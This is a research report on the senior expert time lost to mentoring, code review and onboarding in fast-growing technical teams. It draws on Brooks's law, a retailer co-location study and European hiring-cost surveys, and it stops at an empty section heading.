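# How much senior expert time mentoring, review and onboarding take when a technical team grows fast

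## What takes up an expert's time when a newcomer joins?

When a technical team takes on new people, its experienced members spend part of their week teaching them, answering their questions and checking their work. For a while the team loses output because both the new people and the colleagues who help them work below normal speed. Software engineers have argued since the 1970s about how much output the helpers lose, and labour economists count that loss as part of the cost of hiring. The question has recently come up in AI safety too, where some people who run organisations think a shortage of experienced supervisors holds back growth even when money and applicants are available.

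A senior expert is someone who can do the team's hardest work without help and judge whether others have done it well. A newcomer is someone who has joined a team but does not yet work at full output there, even if they have twenty years' experience as a programmer.

For *A Case Study of Onboarding in Software Teams* (2021), Ju, Sajnani and colleagues interviewed 32 Microsoft developers who had just changed teams and 15 managers who had just received one. One manager's plan was typical. The newcomer spends the first week learning the tools and the source code, and the second learning how customers see the product. The manager expects a thoughtful design for a new capability after three or four months, and independent work after six. Ten of the 15 managers treated independence as the final checkpoint.

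Over those months a senior colleague's hours go to four things, and planned instruction is the easiest to see. Dagenais, Ossher and colleagues (2010), in *Moving into a New Software Project Landscape*, talked to 18 people who had joined projects at IBM, most of them experienced developers. Their colleagues had walked them through installing the development tools, the layout of the code, and sometimes one complete small task. Newcomers waited between a week and two months for a working set-up, and having a colleague as a guide made the installation easier. After that came technical meetings, which helped most when they happened at least weekly and dealt with whatever the newcomer was working on. Instruction takes the most time early on. Oram and Wilson's *Making Software* (2010) links the best outcomes for new Microsoft hires to intensive mentoring in the first month, and a mentor in *Invisible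 Labor* (2025), a study of open-source projects, described mentoring that tapered off over six months and included a lot of pair programming (two people working on the same code together).

Some of an expert's time goes to unplanned questions, which do not show up in anyone's calendar. Nine of the eleven practitioners interviewed for *Effective team onboarding in Agile software development* (Buchan, MacDonell and Yang, 2019) described having a mentor, and they valued help on the spot as well as scheduled meetings. Some preferred to search online first, and a worry about interrupting colleagues too often came up in the interviews. A question that takes a minute to ask can take much longer to answer. One inexperienced mentor in *Invisible Labor* recalled staring at someone's code and having to do research before replying. At IBM, one mentor would come by the newcomer's desk and walk through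 the whole solution.

Reviewing and correcting a newcomer's work also takes up an expert's time. In code review, which most software firms use, another person checks a programmer's proposed change, called a pull request, before the team accepts it. *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2026) examines code review at a large online retailer, where two reviewers typically look at each change. The average change to the main code added 346 lines across seven files and received 6.5 comments of about 16 words each. That is only about a hundred words of feedback, so reviewers presumably spend most of their time reading and understanding the change.

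Extra coordination is what remains. Someone has to divide the work again, and more people have to keep each other informed. The retailer supplies an odd example. Some new hires could not get a desk near their team, and the team's daily meetings then tended to move to video calls. In sixteen teams where this happened, the original members, who still sat together, exchanged 1.71 fewer comments per change than before, relative to teams whose new hire did sit with them. (With so few teams the estimate is shaky; its p-value is 0.095.)

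Across a whole workforce, mentoring, onboarding and review seem to take little time. Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Time Warp*, surveyed 484 Microsoft developers, who spent about 5% of their week on code review and ranked mentoring and onboarding among the four activities that took least time. In *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025), the median of 100 respondents reported about three hours of review a week, though a few reported as many as 16. But these figures cover developers in general, whether or not they had a newcomer to look after, so they are weak evidence of the load on the few people who do most of the teaching.

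### Why the work falls on senior people

Much of what a newcomer needs to know is not written down. Most of the IBM newcomers' tasks concerned the detailed design of particular components, and that level of design was often the least documented. One newcomer was working on a bug report when a colleague explained that the team had built the feature that way deliberately, to comply with a standard. Another sat through many architecture meetings early on but only worked out what to ask later, after people who could have answered had moved to a different project.

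Experts are also needed to judge the work, because only someone who knows the standard can do that. *Invisible Labor* describes volunteers whose contributions were wasted because they fell short of the maintainers' standards, which a mentor could have told them about earlier. At the retailer, the reviewer had more experience at the firm than the author in 70% of reviews. A manager there told Emanuel and colleagues that the firm asks "senior, technical folks" to explain the reasoning behind the changes they suggest.

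Still, a good part of the teaching does not need a senior expert. Rastogi, Thummalapenta and colleagues (2015), in *Ramp-up Journey of New Hires*, surveyed 411 recent Microsoft hires, some of whom wrote that colleagues who had just got up to speed helped the most. Two of Buchan and colleagues' interviewees had mentors with less than six months in the job. A recent arrival can teach a newcomer how to install tools and find the right person to ask, but deciding whether a difficult design is sound is harder to delegate. A team that grows very fast also has few people between the newcomers and the senior experts who can take on any of this work.

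### Brooks's law and its two costs

The best-known claim about newcomers is that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." Frederick Brooks stated this law in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), a book of essays on managing software projects, and said he was "oversimplifying outrageously".

Brooks divided the added burden into training and intercommunication. Every worker must learn the technology, the project's aims and the plan of work, so training effort rises in proportion to the number of workers. Intercommunication rises faster. If each part of the task needs separate coordination with every other part, *n* workers form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs: 3 for three workers, 45 for ten and 190 for twenty. Training ends once the newcomer knows the job, while intercommunication continues for as long as the team stays large. A manager can reduce communication by dividing the work into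 separate pieces. Of the two burdens, training draws particularly on senior experts' time.

In an example from Brooks, three people have four months for a job estimated at twelve person-months, but the first quarter of it takes them two months instead of one. Nine person-months of work remain with two months left, so the manager adds two people. One of the three veterans spends the third month training them, while the other two complete two person-months of work. That leaves seven person-months of work for a team of five in the final month, so the job is late even before counting the work lost by dividing the task again. Brooks calculated that, counting only the time lost to training, the manager would have had to add four people to finish on time.

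In *Brooks' Law Repealed?*, McConnell (1999) argued that far less time is lost to training than the law requires, because three people cannot build so much in two months that a newcomer needs a whole month to learn it. McConnell also asked what "later" means when so many schedules were impossible from the start. This second point seems right, and it makes the law hard to test on real projects. McConnell based the first point on experience rather than measurements, though, and Brooks's chapter contains no measurements of training time either.

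**Mentor load** is the share of a senior expert's working time that one newcomer takes up. **Ramp-up time** is the time from joining until a newcomer reaches normal output. **Trainees per mentor** is the number of people one expert supervises at the same time. If each trainee takes a share *m* of the expert's time and the expert has *k* trainees, then 1 − *mk* is left for everything else. At a load of 15%, four trainees take up 60% of the expert's week. Ramp-up time determines how long this lasts. At an average load of 20% over a six-month ramp-up, each newcomer takes 1.2 months of the expert's time.

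In Brooks's example, one veteran trains two newcomers full time, so the mentor load is one half. When Brooks raises the number of newcomers to four, he still has one veteran do all the training, which lowers the load to a quarter, and he doesn't mention the change. If the load stayed at one half, four newcomers would occupy two veterans. Eight person-months of work would then remain for seven people with one month left, so the job would be late again. Finishing on time would take six newcomers, with all three veterans doing nothing but training for a month. At any load above one half, no number of newcomers would be enough.

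Which version is more realistic depends on how the expert spends the time. A lecture takes as long for four listeners as for two, but reviewing four people's work takes about twice as long as reviewing two people's.

### Alignment research and the idea of a surge

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. A surge is a rapid, deliberate expansion of staff on urgent work. Nobody knows whether alignment research will have a surge, or how big it would be. The forum post *There should be more AI safety orgs* compares the problem with the Manhattan Project (130,000 people) and the Apollo programme (400,000). Assuming 100 to 500 people worked full-time on alignment when the post was written, it estimates that the field would grow roughly a thousandfold. Its author calls this speculative, and the size of those two projects is not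 evidence that alignment research could use that many people.

Going from 500 people to 130,000 takes about eight doublings, and each doubling brings in one newcomer for every person already there, senior or not. Among the eight Microsoft product groups that Rastogi and colleagues studied, the largest share of new hires over a product release was 49%, or about one doubling in the two to four years that a release lasted.

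MATS Research, part of a programme that trains AI safety researchers under mentors, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. The interviewees described many talented juniors and few people able to supervise them, and said each senior researcher can take on only so many before quality drops. The hardest skill to pass on was "research taste", which means picking promising directions, giving a project a sensible scope, and setting priorities without constant guidance. This is unwritten knowledge, like the deliberate bug at IBM, with the added difficulty that it may take months to find out whether a research idea is good.

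*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of about three years of posts and documents on hiring, reached much the same view. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) called research management a substantial bottleneck; a research manager supports junior researchers' planning and progress so that the mentor can focus on technical questions. The three findings are not independent. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, based its article on a conversation with Ryan Kidd of MATS, who also helped to direct the MATS interviews, and the review draws on what people in the field had already written about it. The MATS author also describes the result as impressions from interviews, not a quantitative study.

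Senior time can be scarce without being the limiting resource, which is the input that would raise output most if the team had a little more of it. Some larger organisations in the MATS interviews had room for more people but could not hire them because of internal headcount rules.

### The kinds of evidence

Interviews show what mentors do, but none of the onboarding studies above measured how long mentors spend doing it. Most of the interviewees were newcomers. For *Struggles of New College Graduates in their First Software Development Job*, Begel and Simon (2008) spent 85 hours watching eight new graduates at work at Microsoft, rather than the colleagues who helped them. Estimates of how much time experts spend have to come from other sources.

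Output logs are the most direct source. A firm's code system records who wrote what and when, so a researcher can see whether experienced engineers write less code when newcomers are nearby. Help given aloud at a desk leaves no record, so Emanuel and colleagues treat their estimate of the extra written feedback between people who sit together as a lower bound on the extra help. Measured ramp-up time also depends on which output is counted. Rastogi and colleagues define it as the time a new hire takes to reach the median output of existing employees, and new hires reached that median first for changes submitted, later for lines changed, and last for files changed.

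Employer surveys cover far more occupations. *The costs of hiring skilled workers* (Blatter, Muehlemann and Schenker, 2012) uses Swiss data in which firms report the cost of recruiting new workers and adapting them to the job. Such surveys can include disruption cost, which is the working time colleagues lose when they informally help a new hire. However, someone at the firm has to estimate those hours, and the estimate averages over all colleagues and all kinds of skilled work, so it may be far from the time a single senior expert spends.

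Simulation models let researchers compare the effects of adding people to a project at different speeds. Wikipedia's *Brooks's law* cites a 1999 model by Hsia, Hsu and Kung, who found that adding people to a late project always raised its cost but did not always delay it. Such models need a figure for training time, and their results are unreliable if that figure is a guess.

Programme records come from organisations whose main business is supervising trainees, such as hospitals, air forces and AI safety fellowships. The fellowships are fixed-term research training programmes, and they publish how many fellows (participants) and mentors they had. Programme records give real numbers of trainees per mentor for alignment research or work close to it. But the organisers chose those numbers, usually with carefully selected mentors and fellows, and a programme that has always given each mentor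 three fellows has no record of what happens when a mentor has six.

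## How much less do experienced engineers produce when they mentor?

The most direct evidence comes from the online retailer whose new hires could not always get a desk near their team. Emanuel and colleagues used its records to compare engineers who sat with all their teammates and engineers who did not. When a team sat together, its longer-serving engineers gave more feedback and wrote less code. Their output on the firm's main code seems to have fallen by about a quarter, but that figure depends on a guess about how much they normally wrote, and some of the drop may have had nothing to do with mentoring.

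A "senior" engineer in this study is anyone with at least sixteen months at the firm, where the average engineer was 29 years old. Many people with that much service cannot yet do their team's hardest work unaided, so the group is much broader than senior experts. If newcomers take their hardest questions to a few experts, those experts probably lose more output than the average senior engineer in the study.

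### What changed when the offices closed

Before the pandemic, the retailer's headquarters had two buildings about ten minutes' walk apart. Of the 1,055 engineers in the main comparison, 637 had every teammate in their own building. The other 418 were on teams split between the buildings, often because no desk was free near the team when somebody joined. In March 2020 the offices closed and everyone worked from home, so desk location no longer mattered.

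The closures make it possible to separate the effect of sitting together from other differences between the teams. If the co-located engineers had received more comments only because their work needed more discussion, they would have kept receiving more at home. Emanuel and colleagues therefore compared the gap between the two groups before and after the closures, and attributed the change to the loss of proximity. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that comments to the two groups would otherwise have followed parallel trends, as they did in the months before the closures.

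The records cover August 2019 to December 2020 and contain 29,809 changes to the main code and 174,014 review comments. While the offices were open, co-located engineers received 1.92 more comments per change than engineers on split teams, after adjusting for the size of the change and for the engineer's age, length of service and type of work. After the offices closed, the gap was 0.57, a drop of 1.35. Comparing each engineer only with their own earlier record puts the drop at 1.47, which is 18.3% of the 8.04 comments per change that co-located engineers received while the offices were open.

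Most of the lost feedback had come from seniors. Their comments fell by 1.09 per change relative to split teams, while the fall in juniors' comments was too small to distinguish from zero. Juniors received 2.03 fewer comments per change, and seniors received 1.13 fewer. Comments from people outside the team showed no effect, which supports the comparison because the closures changed both groups' distance to outsiders in much the same way.

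About 90% of the engineers on split teams built tools for other parts of the firm, compared with 37% of the co-located ones. To account for this difference, Emanuel and colleagues allowed each type of engineering work its own month-by-month trend. They also found a similar loss of feedback among the internal-tools engineers alone.

### The loss in code

Emanuel and colleagues count output in "programs", meaning single changes submitted to the code. While the offices were open, seniors on co-located teams wrote 0.76 fewer programs a month than seniors on split teams. After the offices closed, that gap disappeared, and the seniors on co-located teams gained 0.58 programs a month relative to the others. Their output may only have fallen less rather than risen, since output fell across the board after the closures, as Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2025) noted in an earlier version of the paper.

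The smaller figure is the better estimate of the cost, because the 0.76 could include lasting differences between the people in the two groups.

Turning 0.58 programs a month into a percentage takes some guesswork. The appendix table on output gives an average only for all co-located engineers, juniors included, which was 1.71 programs a month before the closures. If seniors wrote about as many as everyone else, they would have written 1.71 + 0.58 = 2.29 programs a month had they not sat with their teams, so they lost 0.58 / 2.29, or 25%. Emanuel and colleagues also measured lines of code and files changed, and the same calculation gives similar percentages for both.

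| Monthly output on the main code | Average for all co-located engineers before the closures | Seniors' relative gain after the closures | Implied loss while sitting together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | 1.71 | 0.58 | 25% |
| Lines added | 321 | 134 | 29% |
| Files changed | 9.64 | 3.50 | 27% |

The loss was 19% if seniors actually wrote 2.5 programs a month, and 33% if they wrote 1.2. Sampling error adds further uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval around 0.58 runs from about 0.23 to 0.93, which implies a loss of 12% to 35% under the original assumption.

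A quarter of an engineer's code is also much less than a quarter of the working week. A senior who normally programs for twenty hours a week and loses a quarter of that loses five hours, or an eighth of a forty-hour week. One who normally programs for ten hours loses two and a half. The figures for this period also cover only the firm's main code. Later records of all its code show engineers writing 7.8 programs a month, so the main code may hold only a minority of their work. If mentoring pushed seniors towards smaller jobs outside the main code, the true loss was smaller than the measured one.

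### The return to the office

The closures coincided with a pandemic, which could also have affected the two groups' output. The firm later reversed the change, which provides a second test. It called engineers back to the office for two days a week in 2022 and three in 2023. By then headquarters had a single building, so Emanuel and colleagues compared teams based entirely there with teams that had at least one member in another city or working permanently from home.

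Under the two-day rule, engineers came in only 0.6 days a week on average, and co-located and distributed teams continued to write similar amounts of code. Under the three-day rule, they came in 1.9 days a week, and engineers on co-located teams wrote 0.91 fewer programs a month than those on distributed teams, a gap of 11.7%. Even then, co-located engineers spent a typical day near only 27% of their teammates, compared with 13% for engineers on distributed teams. Because that difference is small, the effect might be larger if teams sat together all week.

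The more experienced engineers, those aged 29 or over, wrote 1.4 fewer programs a month on co-located teams, while younger engineers showed no detectable difference.

This second test is less reliable than the first. Engineers on co-located teams were already writing 0.31 fewer programs a month while everyone was at home, when their assigned desks should have made no difference, though that gap could easily be chance. Measured against that gap, the further fall under the three-day rule is only 0.60 programs, with a standard error of 0.52. The fall is clear only in comparison with the two-day period. It is also clearer when the engineers are divided by age than by length of service. For those with at least sixteen months at the firm, the fall is not clearly different from zero in either comparison. The results for lines added and files changed are in the same direction but inconclusive. The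 return to the office therefore supports the direction of the earlier result, but the 11.7% is weak evidence on its own.

### What the firm got in exchange

Newer engineers' code improved while the seniors' output fell. The firm's later records show that, under the three-day rule, engineers with less than sixteen months' service whose teams sat together became 2.7 percentage points less likely to make a change that broke something and had to be undone at once. That is a big improvement, since only about 3.5% of all programs caused such a problem. These engineers also became 5.5 points less likely to add a file that someone deleted within six months, although this estimate is less certain (p = 0.097). Code quality barely changed among older and longer-serving engineers.

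Some of the improvement lasted. While everyone was working from home and getting similar amounts of feedback, engineers who had sat with their teams before the pandemic were 3.09 percentage points less likely to introduce bugs than those who had not. According to the 2025 version of the paper, the others took years to catch up.

The firm lost some of the benefit when engineers left. During the closures, 1.2% of the formerly co-located engineers left for better jobs each month, compared with 0.9% of similar engineers from split teams. The firm also changed whom it hired once juniors could no longer sit beside their teachers. In the first version of the paper, Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2023) report that the lowest grade of engineer made up 55% of hires before the closures and 37% after them, while the share of hires unlikely to need much training rose from 23% to 40%. This is what one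 would expect if the firm found it harder to train people, though other things could explain the shift, such as experienced people being more willing to change jobs when they did not have to move house.

Mentoring reduces seniors' output straight away, while the improvement in newcomers' work comes over the following months and years. A patient employer might be happy with this exchange, but the timing is awkward when a team is growing fast.

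### How much of the loss was mentoring?

Emanuel and colleagues think mentoring explains why senior engineers produce less when they sit with their teammates, and they have some good evidence. But their numbers don't rule out other causes, because people who sit together also chat, overhear each other and go to lunch.

The seniors wrote too little extra feedback for typing it to explain the loss of a quarter of a month's programming. Sitting together added about 1.09 senior comments per program. The average engineer wrote about 1.8 programs a month, and slightly under half of the engineers were senior, so each senior wrote roughly four more comments a month. At sixteen words a comment, that is about 65 words.

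They also don't seem to have been reviewing many more programs. The number of people who commented on each program, a little under two, hardly changed when the offices closed. But the amount each commenter said did change, as did how often the author came back with a question. Co-located engineers had asked 48% more follow-up questions while the offices were open. So most of the missing time must have gone on activities the review system didn't record. Seniors may have read the code more carefully, or explained it aloud at somebody's desk, which would count as mentoring. They may also have been interrupted more.

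The best evidence against mere interruption is that juniors did not seem to suffer from it. Before the closures they wrote as many programs on co-located teams as on split ones. A noisy office ought to distract a newcomer too. (It is possible that it did, and that the help they got from seniors made up for it.)

The paper's account of whether juniors also lose output has changed over time. In *The Power of Proximity* (2024), a summary for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics blog, the same three economists put the overall loss at 23% of programs and described a loss for juniors as well as seniors. The 2025 version reports that juniors gained 0.30 programs a month relative to split teams when the offices closed, and takes this partly as a sign that they were spending less time dealing with feedback. The 2026 version reports the same gain, but says that juniors had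 lost no output while the offices were open and pulled ahead afterwards because of what they had learned.

The newer explanation fits the better code that these juniors later wrote. But if the 0.30 came from something that affected everybody, such as quiet at home, the same thing presumably accounts for 0.30 of the seniors' 0.58. That leaves 0.28 for mentoring, or about 12% of their output instead of 25%. The data cannot rule this out, because the difference between the two estimates is only about 1.3 times its standard error if they are independent.

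The study may also understate how much mentoring reduces senior engineers' output. Seniors on split teams also mentored, and everyone kept reviewing code from home after the closures. Feedback to the co-located engineers fell by less than a fifth relative to the others. The 0.58 programs are therefore the output lost by mentoring somewhat more rather than somewhat less. Seniors with nobody to teach might have written even more, but the study didn't include any.

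Counting programs measures only part of a senior engineer's work. It leaves out deciding on a design or talking a colleague out of a bad idea, which may be worth more than another change to the code. According to the 2023 version, the firm did not explicitly pay for mentoring, and engineers complained that performance reviews gave more weight to output. Seniors who cared about their pay therefore had some reason to limit their mentoring, so at a firm that rewarded it, seniors might write even less code.

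Finally, the study examines differences in where engineers sit, not in how fast the firm hires. Before the closures, half of the retailer's engineers had been there for eleven months or less, and there was roughly one engineer with under sixteen months' service for every one with more. The loss of a quarter was therefore measured at a workplace with about one junior per senior, and the study cannot show what would happen with three juniors per senior. Its closest test of the effect of a new hire compares teams just before and after somebody joined. In 117 teams whose seating arrangements the hire did not change, the existing members kept commenting on each other's code about as much as before. This suggests that one ordinary hire does not crowd out feedback among existing members, but the comparison does not cover how much code they wrote.

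### Hours of review and mentors' own accounts

Surveys of how developers spend their time offer a rough check on these numbers. If the retailer's seniors programmed for twenty hours a week, they lost about five of those hours by sitting with their teams. Typical developers in *Time Warp* and *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* spent only two or three hours a week on all their reviewing, though AI-written code now adds to that load. The five hours also come on top of whatever reviewing the seniors on split teams were doing. Either the retailer's seniors programmed for far fewer than twenty hours, or formal review is the smaller part of the time a newcomer takes from them. The second explanation fits the 65 words a month. A manager who estimated mentor load by adding up hours of code review would probably get much too low a number.

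Averages also hide uneven loads. A few respondents in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* reported up to sixteen hours, perhaps because they had several newcomers to look after or worked on code that everyone else kept changing. The load may be uneven at the retailer too. In the 2025 version of the paper, senior women gained 1.17 programs a month when they stopped sitting near their teams, compared with 0.55 for senior men, though the difference could be chance.

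Mentors notice that they produce less when they mentor. When Emanuel and colleagues presented their results at the retailer, one senior engineer called them "a punch in the gut". She had felt more productive at home and worried that it was because she was mentoring less. Others on the call nodded. Because she suspected this before she saw the data, her account is decent evidence that the seniors' extra output came partly from teaching less. It doesn't show how many hours mentoring took, which employer surveys try to estimate.

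### Mentoring that nobody records

Some teaching goes uncounted because nobody thinks of it as teaching. Open-source projects publish their code reviews, so outsiders can search them for this teaching. Feng, Chatterjee and colleagues (2022) did this in *Implicit Mentoring* for 37 projects of the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. They counted a comment as implicit mentoring if it offered a suggestion, an instruction or help with an error and explained why. Just pointing out that a change has no test did not count.

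Two of the researchers sorted 384 comments by hand according to whether they contained implicit mentoring. They then trained a program to do the same and ran it on 511,314 comments from 107,895 pull requests. It found implicit mentoring in 72,892 comments, or about one in seven, and in 27% of the pull requests. Of the people who commented on others' code, 63% had written at least one such comment. In a third of the pull requests with any mentoring, two or more people had provided it.

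The share of comments that explain their reasoning looks far higher at the retailer. Outside engineers whom Emanuel and colleagues hired to rate a sample put it at 51%. The two groups of raters used different criteria, which may account for part of the gap. But the retailer's managers also ask senior people to explain themselves, and volunteers have no manager.

The Apache figures also bear on whether mentors have to be senior. Feng and colleagues compared when each mentor and mentee had first contributed to the project. The mentor had started more than six months earlier in half of the cases and more than six months later in 16%. In the other 34%, they had started within six months of each other. These dates don't show that beginners can do half of all mentoring, because a programmer with twenty years' experience may have joined the project last month. In 66% of cases, the mentor had previously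 submitted more pull requests than the mentee. Even so, people of similar standing evidently explain a good deal to each other, as with the new Microsoft hires who got the most help from colleagues only slightly ahead of them.

Feng and colleagues counted comments, not hours, so their data cannot show what the mentors gave up. Their interviews suggest that some gave up a lot. One contributor said that mentors get no recognition and usually mentor once and then leave. Another said that "our leads are burned out by too much of [mentoring]", and was trying to work out which of the people they had already trained could take over some of it.

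## How long does the cost last, and does it rise when hiring speeds up?

A new skilled worker in Switzerland or Germany takes nearly four months to reach normal output. Employers there estimate that colleagues lose between three and ten weeks of working time helping each one. Software developers also need a few months on small projects and can need a year on a large one. Each extra hire costs a firm more when it hires faster, but economists have clearly shown this only for the cost of finding people. Nobody seems to have measured whether colleagues also spend more time on each newcomer.

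The best figures come from surveys about apprenticeships. Researchers ask employers what an outside hire costs because a firm that trains its own apprentices avoids some of that cost.

### How employers count the cost of a hire

In *The Impact of Hiring Costs for Skilled Workers on Apprenticeship Training*, Aepli, Muehlemann and colleagues (2024) calculate the cost of a hire as the sum of search, adaptation and disruption costs.

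Search cost, *s*, is what the firm spends before a new hire starts work. It includes advertisements, agency fees and the wages paid for the hours staff spend on applications and interviews.

Adaptation cost, *a*, is mostly the output the firm loses while the newcomer works below normal speed. German employers report how productive the newcomer was at first, compared with an average skilled worker, and how long the gap lasted. The researchers then assume the gap closed steadily. A newcomer who starts at 60% and gains ten percentage points a month averages 25% below normal over four months, so the firm loses one month of work. Swiss employers estimate the average shortfall directly. Adaptation cost also includes course fees and wages paid during courses.

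Disruption cost, *r*, is the time colleagues lose giving informal help, multiplied by their wages. It is the part closest to mentor load, though experts also spend time on search when they interview candidates.

*Hiring costs and labor market tightness* (Muehlemann and Strupler Leiser, 2018) puts the average cost of a hire in Switzerland at about 16 weeks' wages. Adaptation makes up 53% of this, disruption 26% and search 21%. Disruption therefore costs about 4.2 weeks' wages (0.26 × 16). If the helpers earn the same as the newcomer, that is about 166 hours of their time at forty hours a week.

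*The Structure of Hiring Costs in Germany* (Muehlemann and Pfeifer, 2013) puts the adaptation period at 3.75 months in both Germany and Switzerland, and about 3.25 months in California. Spread over 3.75 months, 166 hours is about ten hours a week, or a quarter of one colleague's time if that person gave all the help. If the helpers earned 50% more than the newcomer, the same cost would equal seven hours a week. The surveys record total hours, not when colleagues spent them, but the load was probably higher than these averages in the first month.

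Aepli and colleagues give newer figures. In 2016, Swiss firms spent €15,800 to €16,700 on a hire, including €3,500 to €3,900 for disruption. In 2017–18, German firms spent €10,000 to €11,100, but about half of that, €5,000 to €5,800, was for disruption. Dividing each amount by the usual wage in the occupation gives the cost in weeks.

| Weeks' wages per hire | Search | Adaptation | Disruption | Total |
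|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland 2016, firms without apprentices | 2.1 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 13.2 |
| Switzerland 2016, firms with apprentices | 2.4 | 7.8 | 2.9 | 13.0 |
| Germany 2017–18, firms without apprentices | 2.1 | 7.0 | 9.7 | 18.8 |
| Germany 2017–18, firms with apprentices | 1.9 | 6.3 | 8.5 | 16.7 |

Search and adaptation take a similar number of weeks in Germany and Switzerland, but disruption is about three times as large in Germany. German newcomers seem unlikely to need three times as much help, since they adapt about as quickly as Swiss ones and both countries train skilled workers through similar apprenticeships. The surveys also differed. Interviewers questioned German employers in person and asked about the last person hired, while Swiss employers filled in a form online. Hours of informal help are hard to remember, and small changes in how employers are asked about them could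 change the answers a lot.

The person answering usually made decisions about training or personnel, and probably knows what a course cost but may have little idea how often the newcomer asked colleagues for help. Answers also varied widely between firms. Among German firms without apprentices, disruption cost averaged €5,750 with a standard deviation of €9,500, which means that a minority of very large answers pulled the average up. The typical firm probably loses less than the table suggests.

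Still, omitting disruption would be worse than measuring it badly. The 2007 German survey had no question about it, and Muehlemann and Pfeifer put the total at only €4,700 per hire. When the 2012–13 survey included one, search and adaptation still came to between €4,300 and €4,800, and disruption added another €4,000 to €4,800 in colleagues' time, roughly doubling the total.

These numbers are also a check on Brooks's example, in which each newcomer takes half a month (about 2.2 weeks) of a veteran's time. McConnell thought this was too much for such a young project, but employers' estimates for an ordinary hire are all higher, even in Switzerland. However, the employers counted the time of everyone who helped, and most of the jobs were outside software.

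### Ramp-up times for software developers

Rastogi and colleagues wrote in 2017 that new hires at Microsoft and similar companies often need several weeks to become as productive as existing employees. The managers Ju and colleagues interviewed expected new hires to work independently only after about six months. Both can be true, because a developer may submit a normal number of changes long before anyone trusts them to design a new feature alone.

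In task records from three small and medium-sized software projects, the number of tasks a developer finished each month levelled off within a few months of joining. On a fourth, large project, this took up to twelve months. But the tasks also became harder, and developers' productivity, adjusted for difficulty, kept rising throughout the three years on record. Developers also moved steadily towards tasks that mattered more to customers, to the rest of the system and to the project's future.

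The plateau in task counts is therefore a poor guide to when a newcomer can take over from a senior expert. Someone may stop needing help with routine work after four months and still be years away from judging the most difficult work. Their questions may even become harder for recent arrivals to answer.

New hires also need time to learn whom to ask. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023) followed more than 10,000 people who joined Microsoft in the first three months of 2022 in *Large Scale Analysis of New Employee Network Dynamics*. The newcomers' networks grew gradually, but after six months they still fell well short of those of longer-serving employees. Remote work was widespread then, so office-based newcomers might catch up sooner. Newcomers with few contacts presumably keep asking the same colleagues for help, which would concentrate the load on those colleagues.

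Microsoft's more recent figures cover the start of ramp-up. The company aims for a first pull request within seven days and a tenth within the next few weeks (Houck, Bozarth and colleagues, 2026, *EngThrive*). One organisation of about 4,000 developers tried to beat the seven-day target by giving new hires a trivial first task, such as fixing a typo. Their first pull requests came 30% sooner, and over their first twelve months they submitted 23% more pull requests than a control group.

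In interviews, the newcomers said that the first change had made them set up their tools and learn how the team worked. This is plausible because some IBM newcomers had waited up to two months for a working set-up. FirstMate, an AI onboarding assistant that automates much of the set-up and helps people find documentation, cut the time to a first pull request by 65%.

These are large effects for so little effort, but the 23% should be read with some caution because Houck and colleagues don't explain how the organisation chose the two groups. Teams that prepared a first task may also have looked after their newcomers better in other ways. More pull requests also need more review, so a newcomer who starts contributing in the first week could take up more of a senior colleague's time that month than one who is still waiting for system access, even if the firm gains over the year.

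### Does the next hire cost more than the last one?

Blatter and colleagues found that hiring twice as many people costs more than twice as much in Switzerland. The average cost of a hire was 10 to 17 weeks' wages, depending on the size of the firm. The marginal cost, which is the amount one more hire adds to the firm's total bill, reached 24 weeks' wages. Costs also rose with the hiring rate, the number of hires relative to the skilled workers already at the firm.

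The pattern is similar in Germany. Muehlemann and Pfeifer compared 1,001 firms that had hired skilled workers in the previous three years. After allowing for size, wages, occupation and industry, they found that the total cost of hiring rose in proportion to the number of hires raised to the power of 1.33. Doubling the number of hires therefore multiplies the total cost by about 2.5 and raises the average cost per hire by about 26%. For firms hiring twenty or more people, one further hire cost up to €7,000, compared with an overall average of €4,700.

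It would be natural to blame this on overworked colleagues, but the evidence points more clearly to search. Muehlemann and Pfeifer analysed recruitment and adaptation costs separately and got these results:

| Component | Change in cost per hire when hires double | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | +27% | +14% to +41% |
| Adaptation | +32% | −19% to +115% |

The rise in recruitment cost is clear. The estimated rise in adaptation cost is slightly larger, but so imprecise that the true cost could fall or double. The survey did not measure disruption. Blatter and colleagues describe their costs as covering recruitment and adaptation, so their 24 weeks may leave out disruption too. Neither study can show how much of the rise comes from colleagues' time.

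In Switzerland, colleagues might lose roughly 4.2 to 6.2 weeks to a marginal hire. The low figure is the usual loss and assumes that disruption does not rise at all. The high figure assumes that the hire costs 24 weeks' wages in all and that disruption keeps its 26% share. The range combines two studies that may have counted different things, and disruption could rise faster than the other costs in a firm where everyone with the right knowledge is already busy.

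Muehlemann and Pfeifer did find one sign of strain inside the firm, as newcomers lagged further behind established workers where employers had hired more people. There was also weaker evidence that newcomers spent more time in training, but their adaptation period did not last longer. Newcomers may have got less help when there were more of them, or firms filling many posts at once may have accepted weaker candidates. The survey cannot separate these explanations. Because it compares different firms at one time, it also cannot rule out that firms with costly newcomers differ in some other way.

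The labour market also affects costs, again mainly through search. Muehlemann and Strupler Leiser found that Swiss search costs were higher when there were more vacancies for each unemployed person. In Germany, recruitment costs were about 5% lower for each additional percentage point of local unemployment, though this result was only marginally significant, and adaptation costs showed no clear relationship with unemployment. Aepli and colleagues found that Swiss firms that had trouble finding suitable workers paid 25% more per hire in 2009, and 47% more in 2016, than firms that did not. A team that expands while its competitors are also expanding may therefore pay more for each hire without spending more time teaching them.

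Search may also cost much more than employers report. In *Labor Demand on a Tight Leash*, Bossler and Popp (2024) inferred its cost from how German firms changed their employment when workers became scarce. They estimated the cost before a worker starts at 40% of a year's wages, or about 21 weeks of wages, while the German employers in the table reported about two weeks. The estimate comes from an economic model, so it depends on assumptions that a survey avoids. But if it is even roughly right, disruption is a much smaller share of the full cost of hiring than the surveys imply, although colleagues would still lose the same number of weeks.

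### The Penrose effect

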